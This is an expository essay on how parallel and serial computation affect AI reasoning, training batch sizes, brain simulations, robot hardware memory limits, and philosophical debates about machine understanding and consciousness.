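Separate attempts can even do better than a full chain of thought when speed matters. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models skip their usual long reasoning and give several short answers in parallel. Choosing the best of these sometimes gave higher accuracy than one full chain, with much less waiting. Other methods mix parallel and sequential reasoning. In one comparison in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a search that developed 16 lines of reasoning in parallel improved more with extra computation than a single chain did.

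Sequential computation is therefore most useful when each result determines what to do next, such as when following a route or doing a calculation. Lengthening the chain helps until it is long enough to reach an answer. Parallel computation is more useful when a fresh start might produce a different idea and there is a way to recognise a good one. Sharma and Chopra saw a mild version of this when they asked a model for jokes. Separate attempts covered a wider range of topics, while successive revisions used a richer vocabulary.

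### The same choice in training

A computer has to calculate a model's training updates one after another, but it can process the batch of examples for each update in parallel. A larger batch makes each update more accurate, so training takes fewer sequential updates. Beyond a certain batch size, the updates are already accurate, and extra examples mostly add computation.

Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this critical batch size in 2018. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, give its simplest form as:

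B* = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the gradient, the correction computed from all the training data, and |G|² is its squared length. The term tr(Σ) measures how much the corrections from single examples vary around G. Averaging over B examples divides this variation by B, so at the critical size B* the remaining variation, or noise, equals |G|². Under the simplified conditions that McCandlish and colleagues assumed, an update makes B/(B + B*) of the progress it would make without noise.

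Suppose the critical size is 1,000 examples and training without noise would take 10,000 updates. The cost of each batch size is then:

| Examples per batch | Sequential updates | Total examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 examples cuts the number of updates to less than a fifth and slightly less than doubles the total computation. Increasing it to 10,000 removes fewer than half of the remaining updates and takes more than five times as much computation. A machine with many slow processors therefore has to do extra computation to shorten the sequence of updates, while a machine with fast processors can use small batches and avoid most of that extra computation.

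Merrill and colleagues checked the estimate on OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. They continued training from saved copies of a model with different batch sizes and looked for the batch size at which its prediction error began to rise. This critical size started near zero, grew quickly during training and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. It was similar for models with one billion and seven billion parameters. The formula's estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude, probably because it assumes a simpler training method than the one language models use.

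They then trained the smaller model with a batch that grew from 1,024 to 4,096 documents. For the same amount of text, this took about 89,000 updates, 43% fewer than the 157,000 needed when the batch stayed at 1,024. The prediction error was slightly lower, but the small-batch model did a little better on a measure based on question-answering tests. Using 4,096 documents from the start took 75% fewer updates, and the final prediction error was only slightly higher.

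The critical batch size also grows with the amount of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates it with a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024. The formula gives about 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for D tokens of training text, or about 1.2 million for 10.4 billion tokens of text. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes a test with that amount of text. The best achievable error hardly changed between batches of 256,000 and one million tokens, and differed by at most 0.004 at two million.

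With a trillion tokens of text, the formula gives a critical batch of about 10 million tokens, so training takes about 100,000 updates. A model with a billion parameters would need about 6 × 10^21 operations, using the common rule of six operations per parameter for each token. Either example machine would take about 1.9 years to do these at full throughput. If the model has 20 layers, and each takes 100 rounds forward and 100 back, the many-lane machine needs about 46 days for the sequential steps in all the updates. Waiting for those steps would add at most about 7% to its training time.

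A machine with many slow processors could thus train a language model almost as quickly as a machine with a few fast ones, but be much slower at using it to reason. This is partly because researchers developed transformers for highly parallel chips and chose a design that can process a whole text at once during training. These experiments can't show how well a model designed from the start for a few very fast processors would work.

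### Why the results don't transfer directly to brains

Loops in the brain's connections free it from the fixed depth that limits a transformer. A signal can pass through the same neurons repeatedly, so the computation gets deeper the longer a person thinks. Liu and colleagues count artificial networks with similar loops among the methods that can solve inherently serial problems.

The many-lane machine's times don't apply to brains either, because a neuron combines about a thousand inputs in one step. If neurons could do the work of a whole transformer layer in 5 milliseconds, a 96-layer pass would take about half a second, and the chain of 24,576 tokens would take a little over three hours instead of 27 days. A fast typist would need almost as long to type that much text. A brain could therefore run through roughly this many layers for each word at a human pace, though there is no evidence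 that it uses its time this way.

A language model writing a chain of thought also has to choose a single token at the end of each pass before the next pass can begin. A person doesn't have to put every intermediate result into words, and the activity of millions of neurons can carry over from one moment to the next, so a brain might need far fewer steps than a language model to solve the same problem. Or it might need more, because it has no exact record of earlier steps to consult.

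A language model can learn from 10 million tokens in one update because the text already exists, whereas a person's experiences arrive one after another, and what the person does now affects what happens next. A robot that learned only from its own experience would have the same difficulty, because adding processors or making them faster would not speed up physical events such as a cup falling. It could learn faster by practising in a simulation, where many processors could simulate separate falls at once and fast processors could simulate each fall in less time than a real one takes.

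## Memory and communication limits in brain simulations and robot computers

The timings for the two example machines assume that data always reach the processors in time. On real machines, data often arrive late, and a computer with as much throughput as a brain may then get far less done than that throughput would allow.

Moravec's trouble with the Connection Machine in 1992 is an example of a communication limit. He reported to Hanson that he got 40 million instructions per second from it, which is only about 10,000 for each of its 4,096 processors. His desktop computer managed 20 million. His program plotted evidence from a robot's sensors on a map of its surroundings. It repeatedly had to line up two grids of data in different ways, and each new alignment meant sending numbers across the machine from processor to processor.

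Moravec thought the later CM-5 would have been more useful, because it connected processors like the one in his desktop computer through a more flexible network, but the smallest CM-5 cost a few million dollars. Dividing a task among thousands of processors scatters its data, which the processors then have to exchange. A machine with few processors avoids some of that traffic, but it has to move a lot of data to those few processors.

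### Traversed edges per second

Grace measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS). This measure comes from a benchmark in which a computer builds a graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges, and then searches it by following edges from point to point. Following an edge takes hardly any arithmetic, but the next point may be anywhere in memory, so the score depends mainly on how fast the computer can fetch and send data.

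Nobody can run the traversed edges per second (TEPS) benchmark on a brain, so Grace counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge. She multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. When she published this in May 2015, IBM's Sequoia supercomputer held the record with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. By her estimate, the brain was between about equal to Sequoia and 28 times as fast.

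Sequoia could also perform about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 20 times Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 for the brain. A machine with much more processing power than the brain could thus still have been far behind it in communication. Sequoia could perform nearly 900 arithmetic operations for every edge it followed in the benchmark, while the simplest model of a synapse needs one operation per spike.

Both figures are more than ten years old, and Sequoia's owners dismantled it in 2020. The estimate for the brain is also rough. Grace based it on how often neurons fire because measuring how often synapses pass on spikes had proved too hard. A search through an artificial graph may also represent the brain's traffic poorly, because much of that traffic stays within a small region.

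### Three large brain simulations

Simulations of networks of neurons are a more direct test, because they make a computer carry something like the brain's own traffic.

| Computer and network | Neurons | Synapses | Computer's throughput | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, random network (2013) | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | about 10^16 FLOP/s | 2,482 seconds |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex (2025) | about 9 million | 26 billion | about 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s | up to 32 seconds |
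| LineShine, human-sized network (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s | not reported |

The K computer was a Japanese supercomputer with ten times the throughput of Carlsmith's 10^15. According to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), the network simulated on the K computer was about 1% of the size of the brain's, and one second of its activity took about 40 minutes to simulate. The final figures in the table come from *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014).

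Arithmetic can have taken very little of that time. Kunkel and colleagues say that each neuron needs about ten floating-point operations per time step. A simulated second had 10,000 steps, so 1.86 billion neurons needed about 1.9 × 10^14 operations. Each neuron fired 4.5 times a second on average, so about 5 × 10^13 spikes arrived at synapses. Even if each arrival required ten more operations, the K computer could have done all the arithmetic in less than a tenth of a second.

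Kunkel and colleagues found that most of the program's operations fetched data from scattered places in memory to deliver spikes. In *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck*, Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2022) explain why this is slow. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache and predicts which data it will need next. A spike's targets are in essentially random locations, so the prediction fails and the processor has to wait for main memory.

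Dividing the network among so many processors made the problem worse. The program sent every spike to all 663,552 processor cores in use. Each neuron had only about 6,000 connections, so at least 99% of the cores had no use for any given spike. Kunkel and colleagues also ran a network of 11,250 neurons on a single core, which took 35.5 seconds per simulated second. Each core of the K computer handled only about 2,800 neurons but took 70 times as long. The two cores may have differed in speed, but most of the gap probably comes from spreading the network across the machine. A computer with fewer, faster cores would have had to send each spike to fewer places.

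Memory size was another limit. Storing the synapses took about a petabyte (10^15 bytes), and this determined how many neurons each core could hold, not the amount of computation. Von Neumann had expected artificial machines to have this problem. Part of the problem was the software, though. In *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018) redesigned the program so that the memory each process needs no longer grows with the size of the whole network.

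The mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku, the K computer's successor, had far fewer neurons but modelled each in much more detail. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each neuron consisted of hundreds of interacting compartments. The simulation ran 32 times slower than real time, which he called "quite impressive" because simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower.

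*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the Fugaku simulation sustained 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s, under 2% of the machine's maximum throughput. If that rate applies to the run that took 32 seconds per simulated second, each simulated second needed about 2.3 × 10^17 operations. Fugaku could do that many in about half a second if all its processors were always busy, which would be faster than real time, but the run took 32 times longer than real time.

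Memory bandwidth may have limited the program's speed, but the percentage alone doesn't identify the cause, and nobody has shown that bandwidth was the main one. Slides presented to ASCAC (2021), an American advisory committee on scientific computing, list Fugaku's total memory bandwidth as 163 × 10^15 bytes per second and its peak speed as 488 × 10^15 operations per second on 64-bit numbers. Each 64-bit number takes up eight bytes, so a program that needed a new one from memory for every operation could use only about 4% of the peak.

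Feng and colleagues' own simulation is the first in the table with as many neurons as a human brain. It ran on most of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1.1% of the peak speed of the processors it used. Feng and colleagues identify memory access as the main limit on delivering spikes within each part of the machine. Messages between the parts were too small to use the network at full speed. They averaged 357 bytes, and network links of this kind need packets of several thousand bytes to reach full speed.

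Combining messages going the same way reduced the problem. A signal in the brain takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, and in the simulation this delay averaged about 76 time steps, so the program could send many spikes before they were due. These changes sped up the whole simulation by 59% to 262% compared with standard communication methods.

A processor running at a low percentage of its peak throughput may still be busy the whole time. Kunkel and colleagues point out that finding an address in memory is work but isn't a floating-point operation, so FLOP/s is a poor measure of how well these programs run. This is also a reason not to compare a computer with a brain by FLOP/s alone.

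### Simulating a brain and matching its abilities

None of the three simulations was meant to produce intelligent behaviour. RIKEN describes the K computer run, which simulated randomly connected neurons, as a test of the software and the machine. Feng and colleagues modelled the brain at rest, with fixed synapses. Arkhipov said the mouse model lacks learning and detailed input from the senses, and warned that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". Even if these simulations had run in real time, they would therefore not have matched the intelligence of a mouse, let alone that of a person.

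The slowness of the simulations also doesn't prove that a computer needs that much time to match human abilities. A simulation has to deliver every spike to the right place at the right time, whether or not the spike matters to what the brain is doing. Moravec's robot vision program, by contrast, finds edges and motion without representing neurons. Designers who don't have to simulate neurons can also choose methods that read memory in order and keep related data together.

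The simulations are better evidence about a robot whose software, like a brain, must consult a vast store of learned connections in an unpredictable order. Any such program would have the same trouble with memory, even if it didn't model neurons. So it matters a great deal how much stored knowledge a task needs each second, which can't be determined from a brain's throughput or a simulation's speed.

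Learning is even harder to simulate. Kunkel and colleagues say that studying how synapses change takes minutes to hours of simulated time. At the speed of the K computer run, one simulated hour would take more than three months.

### A robot computer with a brain's throughput

A robot has to carry its computer or stay in contact with one, so supercomputers are not the most relevant hardware. NVIDIA sells a small module, the Jetson T5000, for humanoid robots and other machines. Its advertised speed is 2.07 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, but that figure assumes the program can skip half the values because they are zero. Without skipping, the speed is 1.035 × 10^15. The module has therefore reached hardware parity by Carlsmith's central estimate, if operations on numbers with only 16 possible values count. With 8-bit numbers, it can do about 5.2 × 10^14 operations per second.

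The T5000 is also a fairly close match for the few-lane machine. NVIDIA's datasheet lists a top speed of 1.57 × 10^9 cycles per second for its graphics processor. To reach 10^15 operations per second at that speed, it must perform about 660,000 operations at a time. The module has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read 273 gigabytes per second.

Suppose the robot's software had one connection strength for each of 10^14 synapses and used all of them once a second. Sandberg thought that one byte per synapse was about right, so the strengths would take up 10^14 bytes. Using each one takes a multiplication and an addition. The T5000 compares with these requirements as follows:

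| | Needed | T5000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers | 2 × 10^14 operations | 5.2 × 10^14 per second | 0.4 seconds |
| Reading the connection strengths | 10^14 bytes | 2.73 × 10^11 per second | 366 seconds |
| Storing them | 10^14 bytes | 1.28 × 10^11 bytes | room for 0.13% |

The module could finish the arithmetic with more than half a second to spare, but reading the data would take about six minutes, even if all of it fit in the module's memory. The processors would be idle for 99.9% of that time.

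NVIDIA's larger robot computer, the IGX Thor developer kit, can have a separate graphics processor with its own 96 gigabytes of faster memory. By the figures in NVIDIA's datasheet, that memory would still take about 56 seconds to deliver 10^14 bytes.

In this example, the T5000 runs about 950 times slower than it would if it never had to wait for data. With the same slowdown, the few-lane machine in the earlier comparison of a shallow task and a deep one would need about 95 seconds for either task. It would be slower than the many-lane machine on the 50-step task but still much faster on the million-step task.

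### Ways to need less data

The example is deliberately demanding, because it makes the robot read every connection strength every second and use it only once. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and communication, but an engineer building such a robot would have to provide them.

One solution is to read each connection strength once and apply it to many inputs, so that the robot does more arithmetic per byte read. The T5000 would need to apply each 8-bit value to about 950 inputs per read to keep its processors busy. This is possible in vision because a program can look for the same kind of edge in every patch of an image. A language model can do something similar with a long text by processing hundreds of tokens together.

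Reuse is much harder in a long chain of reasoning because the next input doesn't exist until the previous step has finished. The language model in the earlier example used 10^11 operations per token. At two operations per connection strength, it has 5 × 10^10 strengths, which take up 50 gigabytes at one byte each. The T5000 can hold the model but takes 0.18 seconds to read it, and must read it again for every token. A chain of 24,576 tokens would therefore take about 75 minutes, although the arithmetic alone would take only about five seconds.

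Six chains of 4,096 tokens would take about 12.5 minutes, because the robot could write the next token of all six each time it read the model. That is six times as fast as writing one long chain, whereas with perfect memory the few-lane machine took the same time for both. The estimate leaves out the data that the model keeps about earlier tokens. The long chain is still far quicker than on the many-lane machine, which needed about 27 days, but 75 minutes is too long for a robot that has to answer in conversation.

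Because the brain's activity is sparse, a program could also save bandwidth by reading only the connections of neurons that have just fired. A synapse needs no processing until a spike arrives. At an average of 0.1 spikes per second, the robot would have to read 10^13 bytes for each second of brain activity instead of 10^14, which would take the T5000 37 seconds. At one spike per second, this would save nothing compared with reading everything once. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a real simulation of 1.6 billion neurons whose speed also depended on activity. Its slowdown was about 643 times for each spike per second of the average firing rate.

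Sparse activity also makes it harder to predict which data the program will need. Feng and colleagues had their program fetch synapses from memory slightly before using them, and fetching one synapse ahead worked best. Fetching further ahead slowed the program because only a few of the stored synapses were active at any step, so most of the extra data were useless.

Feng and colleagues also saved memory by not storing synapses. Their program chose each neuron's connections with a random-number generator, so it could produce the same connections again whenever the neuron fired by restarting the generator from the same value. Together with a more compact index, this cut the memory needed in their test to 21.8% of the original. Recomputing the connections suits a computer with plenty of throughput and little memory, but it works only because the connections were random and never changed. A robot's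 connection strengths would contain what it had learned, so the program could not reproduce them from a short starting value.

The simplest way to need less data is to use a smaller model. If the robot has to respond 50 times a second, the T5000 can read at most 5.5 gigabytes per response, enough for 5.5 billion connection strengths at one byte each or 11 billion at four bits each. A model thousands of times smaller than the brain might be enough for some of the brain's tasks, because 10^14 bytes is an estimate of what a brain stores, not of what its tasks require.

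### Chips that store data where they compute

Engineers can also move the memory to the processors. Neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates some features of the brain, do this by giving small processing units their own memories. According to *Parallelization of Neural Processing on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022), each SpiNNaker chip has 18 simple processors with private memories for data and programs. The chip also has 128 megabytes of shared memory, but only one processor can use it at a time, so processors that need it at the same time have to queue.

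The private memories are fast but small, so large networks still need memory elsewhere. *A System-on-Chip Based Hybrid Neuromorphic Compute Node Architecture for Reproducible Hyper-Real-Time Simulations* (2022) describes a design that keeps each neuron's changing state in memory on the chip. This makes updates quick, but storing the connections in external memory undermines the benefit.

Dedicated hardware can simulate a small enough network very quickly. The *neuroAIx-Framework* (2023) ran a standard model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time. Even then, a single spike added about 148 billionths of a second to a time step, which its designers presume was mostly memory delay.

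A whole-brain simulation would need about 780,000 SpiNNaker chips to hold 10^14 bytes in their shared memories. Those chips would contain 14 million processors, so the designers would have solved the memory problem by building a much more parallel machine.

The same thing happens with ordinary hardware. About 780 T5000 modules could together store 10^14 bytes. If each module read only its own share, they could all finish in half a second, fast enough for the robot in the example, but their combined processing power would be about 800 times Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. Memory bandwidth comes largely from reading many pieces of memory at once, so a robot that needs a brain-sized store of knowledge may need highly parallel memory even if it has few processors. This is the best hardware argument that less parallelism would be a disadvantage.

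### The limit on a single fast lane

In the theoretical model, where fetching data takes no time, the ideal machine has a single lane running at 10^14 operations per second. Physics rules this machine out for most purposes. Each operation would last 10^-14 seconds, and light travels 300 million metres per second, so a signal could cover at most:

3 × 10^8 m/s × 10^-14 s = 3 × 10^-6 m

That is 3 micrometres, less than the width of a red blood cell. If an operation needs to request a number from memory and receive it before the next operation starts, the number can be at most 1.5 micrometres away.

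If engineers could store each bit in a cube 10 nanometres wide, a sphere with a radius of 1.5 micrometres would hold less than 2 megabytes. At that density, 10^14 bytes would fill a cube almost a millimetre wide, and the processor could do about 300 operations in the time light takes to cross it. The processor could request data early if its needs were predictable, but not if each result determined where to look next.

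The few-lane machine doesn't have this problem. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so each lane could in principle fetch a number from anywhere in a robot's head within one operation. Dividing the throughput among 100,000 lanes also lets engineers put some memory close to each one.

Real computers move data far more slowly than the speed of light allows. On LineShine, a message takes just over a microsecond to travel between neighbouring points in the network, and light would cover 320 metres in that time. Fetching a number directly from the shared memory on a SpiNNaker chip takes more than a tenth of a microsecond. But these delays are short compared with those in the brain. A robot that waited a tenth of a microsecond for memory at every step could still complete a chain of 10 million dependent steps in a second, while a chain of neurons taking 5 milliseconds per step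 would complete 200.

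## Whether parallel processing matters to understanding and consciousness

Suppose engineers solved these memory problems and built a robot that had less parallelism than a brain but behaved as intelligently as a person. People could still disagree about whether the robot understood what it was doing and whether it was conscious, meaning that it had experiences such as seeing red or feeling pain. Timings and test scores are evidence about behaviour, and inferring understanding or consciousness from behaviour requires a further argument.

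### The Chinese room

*Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) argued that no machine understands anything merely because it runs a program. *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990), published in the same issue of *Scientific American*, replied that Searle had not shown this, and that a machine with a brain-like design might well think.

Searle imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which he can't read. People outside pass in more symbols, and an English rule book tells him which ones to hand back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. If the book is good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing what a computer does, so he concludes that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese just by running the program. His argument has three premises:

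- Programs are formal, meaning that their rules ignore what the symbols stand for.
- Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about an election.
- Manipulating symbols by formal rules isn't enough to give them meaning.

If all three are true, running a program isn't enough for a mind. The Churchlands object that the last premise is almost the same as the conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise too. They compare the Chinese room with an imaginary argument against the theory that light is an electromagnetic wave. A man in a dark room pumps a magnet up and down, producing electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the argument concludes that such waves can't be light. The waves are the same kind of thing as light, but their frequency is too low to see, by a factor of 10^15. The Chinese room may likewise seem to lack understanding only because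 people don't yet know what understanding consists of.

Searle answers that physics explains how electromagnetic waves produce light, but symbols have no physical powers to investigate. He considers his premise a logical truth. He argues that nothing about the symbols fixes their meaning, since he could treat them as chess moves and someone looking through the window could interpret them as stock-market predictions.

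This reply works better for a closed room than for a robot. If a program moves a robot's arm towards a cup whenever the cameras show one falling, it is hard to argue that its symbols could equally be about chess. Searle rejects the objection that a robot with cameras and arms could understand, along with several others, because he thinks they all miss the difference between symbols and meanings. But the dispute is over whether the right connections to the world can turn symbols into meanings. The comparison with light shows only that an observer's failure to notice understanding is poor evidence that there is none.

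### Parallel networks and the Chinese gym

The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. They also expected classical AI, which applies rules to symbols, to fail, but their reasons were practical. Computer simulations of vision took far longer than a real visual system, although signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. Programs with large stores of knowledge also had trouble finding the relevant information in time. A neural network doesn't have to search this way, because every input passes through the connections whose strengths hold what it has learned.

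The Churchlands add that a parallel network takes the same time whether each layer has four units or a hundred million, and however complicated its task is. This holds only if each unit in the network has its own physical unit and so few layers can do the task with a practical number of units, which isn't true of every task. The Churchlands themselves say that brains do very badly at problems with little input and many millions of rapid steps.

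The Churchlands' evidence came from the programs and computers of their time. The image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites needs about 10^10 operations per picture, so the less parallel machine could run it in a ten-thousandth of a second if its memory could supply data fast enough. The network has the brain-like structure that the Churchlands favoured, but it doesn't need brain-like hardware to be fast. They therefore had a stronger case for preferring networks to rule-based programs than for preferring massively parallel machines.

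They also argue that networks escape the Chinese room, because a network transforms patterns of activity and doesn't basically work by applying rules to symbols. Searle replies by imagining a Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's units and connections. The gym could answer questions in Chinese, but nobody in it would understand them. He adds that a serial machine can compute anything a parallel one can, as the method of taking units in turn confirms, so one man in a room could do the gym's whole computation. Searle concludes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese by doing this, the gym doesn't either.

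The inference is sound against anyone who thinks that computation alone produces understanding, but it doesn't refute the Churchlands, who think it also matters how a machine arrives at its answers. Searle accepts that a big enough gym might have mental features that no person in it has, but says they would have nothing to do with computation.

The Churchlands point out that no neuron understands English, though a whole brain does. They calculate that a gym of people passing messages, with one person for each connection in a brain, would need at least 10^14 people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They would expect such a gym to think if it copied all the brain's pathways, though they admit there is no guarantee. They assume that thinking depends on the pattern of connections, while Searle assumes that the brain's biochemistry does something the crowd would not.

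Searle's argument that running a program isn't enough for understanding applies however parallel the machine is, so it gives a less parallel robot no special disadvantage. He also says that anything with a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's, just as an electric car needs as much power as a petrol car to go as fast. Those powers could turn out to need many units acting at once, but he doesn't identify them, and he leaves open whether silicon could have them.

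### Dennett on speed

Searle's room would also be far slower than a brain. He would need about three million years, at one operation per second, to do by hand the 10^14 operations that Moravec allows for one second of brain activity. The Churchlands report that Searle considers this irrelevant, because a slow thinker is still a thinker. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) disagrees in *Fast Thinking* and calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in any practical sense.

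Dennett imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower. They compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. If the fast machine takes half a second to react to a falling cup, the slow one takes nearly six days. Dennett is willing to say that the fast machine literally has a mind and that the slow one does not. In his view, speed matters relative to events, so the slow machine would do just as well in a world that was a million times slower.

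Dennett thought that a machine that does one thing at a time would be too slow at recognising patterns and searching memory, even if its signals travelled at the speed of light over microscopic distances. He concluded that controlling human-like behaviour probably takes a massively parallel processor. This counts against a robot that does one thing at a time, but not against one that does 100,000 things at once. By Dennett's standard, the better machine is the one that finishes in time, and if two machines have equal total processing power, the more parallel one will be slower on a chain of a million dependent steps.

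Some of Dennett's reasons for doubting that computers would be fast enough are out of date. He cites Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 times as many as the best parallel computers of the 1980s, and Sejnowski's guess that existing electronic technology would never reach that figure. NVIDIA's T5000 module now reaches it in 4-bit arithmetic, though its memory may be too slow to make use of that speed. Dennett also suggested that molecules inside neurons might do computing that no chip could keep up with, but he thought this argument was probably hopeless.

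Speed is clearly part of acting intelligently, but it's less clear that it is part of understanding, since someone who takes a year to answer a letter may have understood it perfectly. Dennett would not accept that understanding is something beyond acting intelligently, because he thinks the right program, running fast enough to deal with the world, has all the meaning there is to have. He suspects that Searle's real subject is consciousness, because Searle allows that a silicon device might copy a brain's behaviour in real time and still be a "total zombie", with no mental life.

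### Functionalism and gradual replacement

Functionalists think a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is a state that injury causes and that makes a creature distressed and eager to avoid the injury. On this view, any machine with the right causal organisation has the same mental states as a person, whatever it is made of.

The philosopher David Chalmers defends the view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the resulting silicon brain had no experiences, they must either have vanished when one particular neuron was replaced or have faded gradually. If they faded, the person would at some stage sincerely describe a bright red while experiencing a faint pink. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could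 be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that the experience would remain. Kanai and Ma (2026) appeal to the same reasoning in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*.

The silicon brain in this story is as parallel as the original. To make it less parallel, the surgeons would have to keep going, using one fast chip to do the work of two chips by turns, then of four, until 100,000 processors each did the work of a million neurons. Every simulated neuron would still respond at the right moment, so the argument seems to apply at each stage. But the physical arrangement would change a great deal, because most of the neurons' values would sit in memory until a processor reached them. If this machine had to keep a trillion numbers up to date, it would be working on only one in ten million of them at any instant.

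Functionalists therefore have to decide whether the robot still has the same organisation as the brain. Kanai and Ma propose that the states corresponding to the brain's must be real distinctions in the machine, not labels chosen by an observer, and that changing one must have the same later effects as the corresponding change in the brain. The states must also help to produce the machine's present state, which excludes idle backup parts. A number that a processor reads and rewrites in every tick could meet these conditions even though it spends most of the tick in storage. A table of ready-made answers would fail, even if all its answers were right. Kanai and Ma think a conventional computer might pass or fail, depending on how its hardware and software are organised.

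Chalmers's argument makes fading experience seem strange but doesn't rule it out, because the person's words are no evidence about their experience. The chips do everything the neurons did, so the person would describe a bright red whether or not the experience had faded.

Searle objects to functionalism on the grounds that a computer simulation of a stomach doesn't digest pizza, and he sees no reason why a simulation of a brain should produce a mind. A functionalist can answer that a computer simulation of a pocket calculator really does add. Consciousness could be like digestion, which depends on particular chemicals, or like addition, which depends only on organisation. Functionalists assume it is like addition. Kanai and Ma accept that they haven't proved this, and they present their main result as conditional on it.

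### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) leads to a different conclusion about the same robot. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues start from features they think every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and work out what a physical system must be like to have them. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how unified the system is. To calculate it, they compare different ways of cutting the system into parts by how much each cut would change what the system's present state determines about its past and future. Φ is the size of the change from the cut that makes the least difference. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and, according to the theory, the system isn't conscious as a whole.

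According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which applies integrated information theory (IIT), a conventional computer would probably break down into many parts with little causal structure of their own, whatever software it ran. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that even if a program represents billions of connected neurons, those connections have effects only through underlying parts such as the serial processor, so Φ, IIT's measure of integrated information, is low at every level of description. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied IIT to pairs of small systems in which a basic stored-program computer simulated the other system perfectly. Under IIT, the two could behave identically without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system did.

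Under IIT, parallelism alone doesn't make a system conscious. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, yet *Consciousness* (2014) notes that the cortex gives rise to consciousness and the cerebellum doesn't. A network in which signals only travel forward has a Φ of zero, even if a trillion units work at once. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure like a natural brain's would be conscious. The less parallel robot brain would almost certainly fail IIT's test because it passes data between memory and a small number of processors. A conventional machine with many more processors would probably fail too.

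### The unfolding argument

The most damaging objection to IIT begins with the fact that a loop can be "unfolded" into a chain. Kanai and Ma illustrate this with two cells, x and y, that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, x takes y's old value. Meanwhile, y becomes 1 if exactly one of x's old value and an outside input is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. The output is x. With the inputs 1, 0, 0 and 1, the cells go through these values:

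| Step | Input | x (output) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | none | 1 | 1 |

An unfolded version has a separate pair of cells for each row, ten in all, and each pair sends signals only to the next. It produces the same outputs, but its Φ is zero because nothing loops back. A system with a loop can have a Φ above zero.

In principle, someone could unfold a brain in the same way, although an hour of thought at 200 steps per second would take 720,000 copies of every neuron. The unfolded brain would describe its experiences in the same words as the original, so no experiment that relied on what the two said or did could show that only one was conscious. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that this makes theories like IIT either false or untestable.

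Kanai and Ma reply that a researcher can distinguish the loop from its unfolded version by interfering with their internal parts. To hold y at 1 throughout the run, the researcher must fix one cell in the loop but five in the unfolded version. This shows that the structures differ, but not that the difference affects experience, a question Kanai and Ma leave open.

Supporters of IIT can point to evidence from human brains. The theory led to the Perturbational Complexity Index, which measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* reports high values in about 95% of minimally conscious patients, who show signs of purposeful behaviour such as following an object with their eyes. The index is low in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics. This is good evidence that complex, connected activity accompanies consciousness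 in brains. But it doesn't test what IIT implies about computers, and a functionalist can accept it because brains in those states also differ in what they can do.

In September 2023, critics of IIT posted a letter online that, according to The New York Times (2025), set off heated argument on social media. They later explained their objections in more detail in the commentary *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), which called the theory's core claims "untestable even in principle". In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied that the attacks exposed a crisis in the functionalist approach. The New York Times quotes them as saying the critics' letter "had much fervor and little fact".

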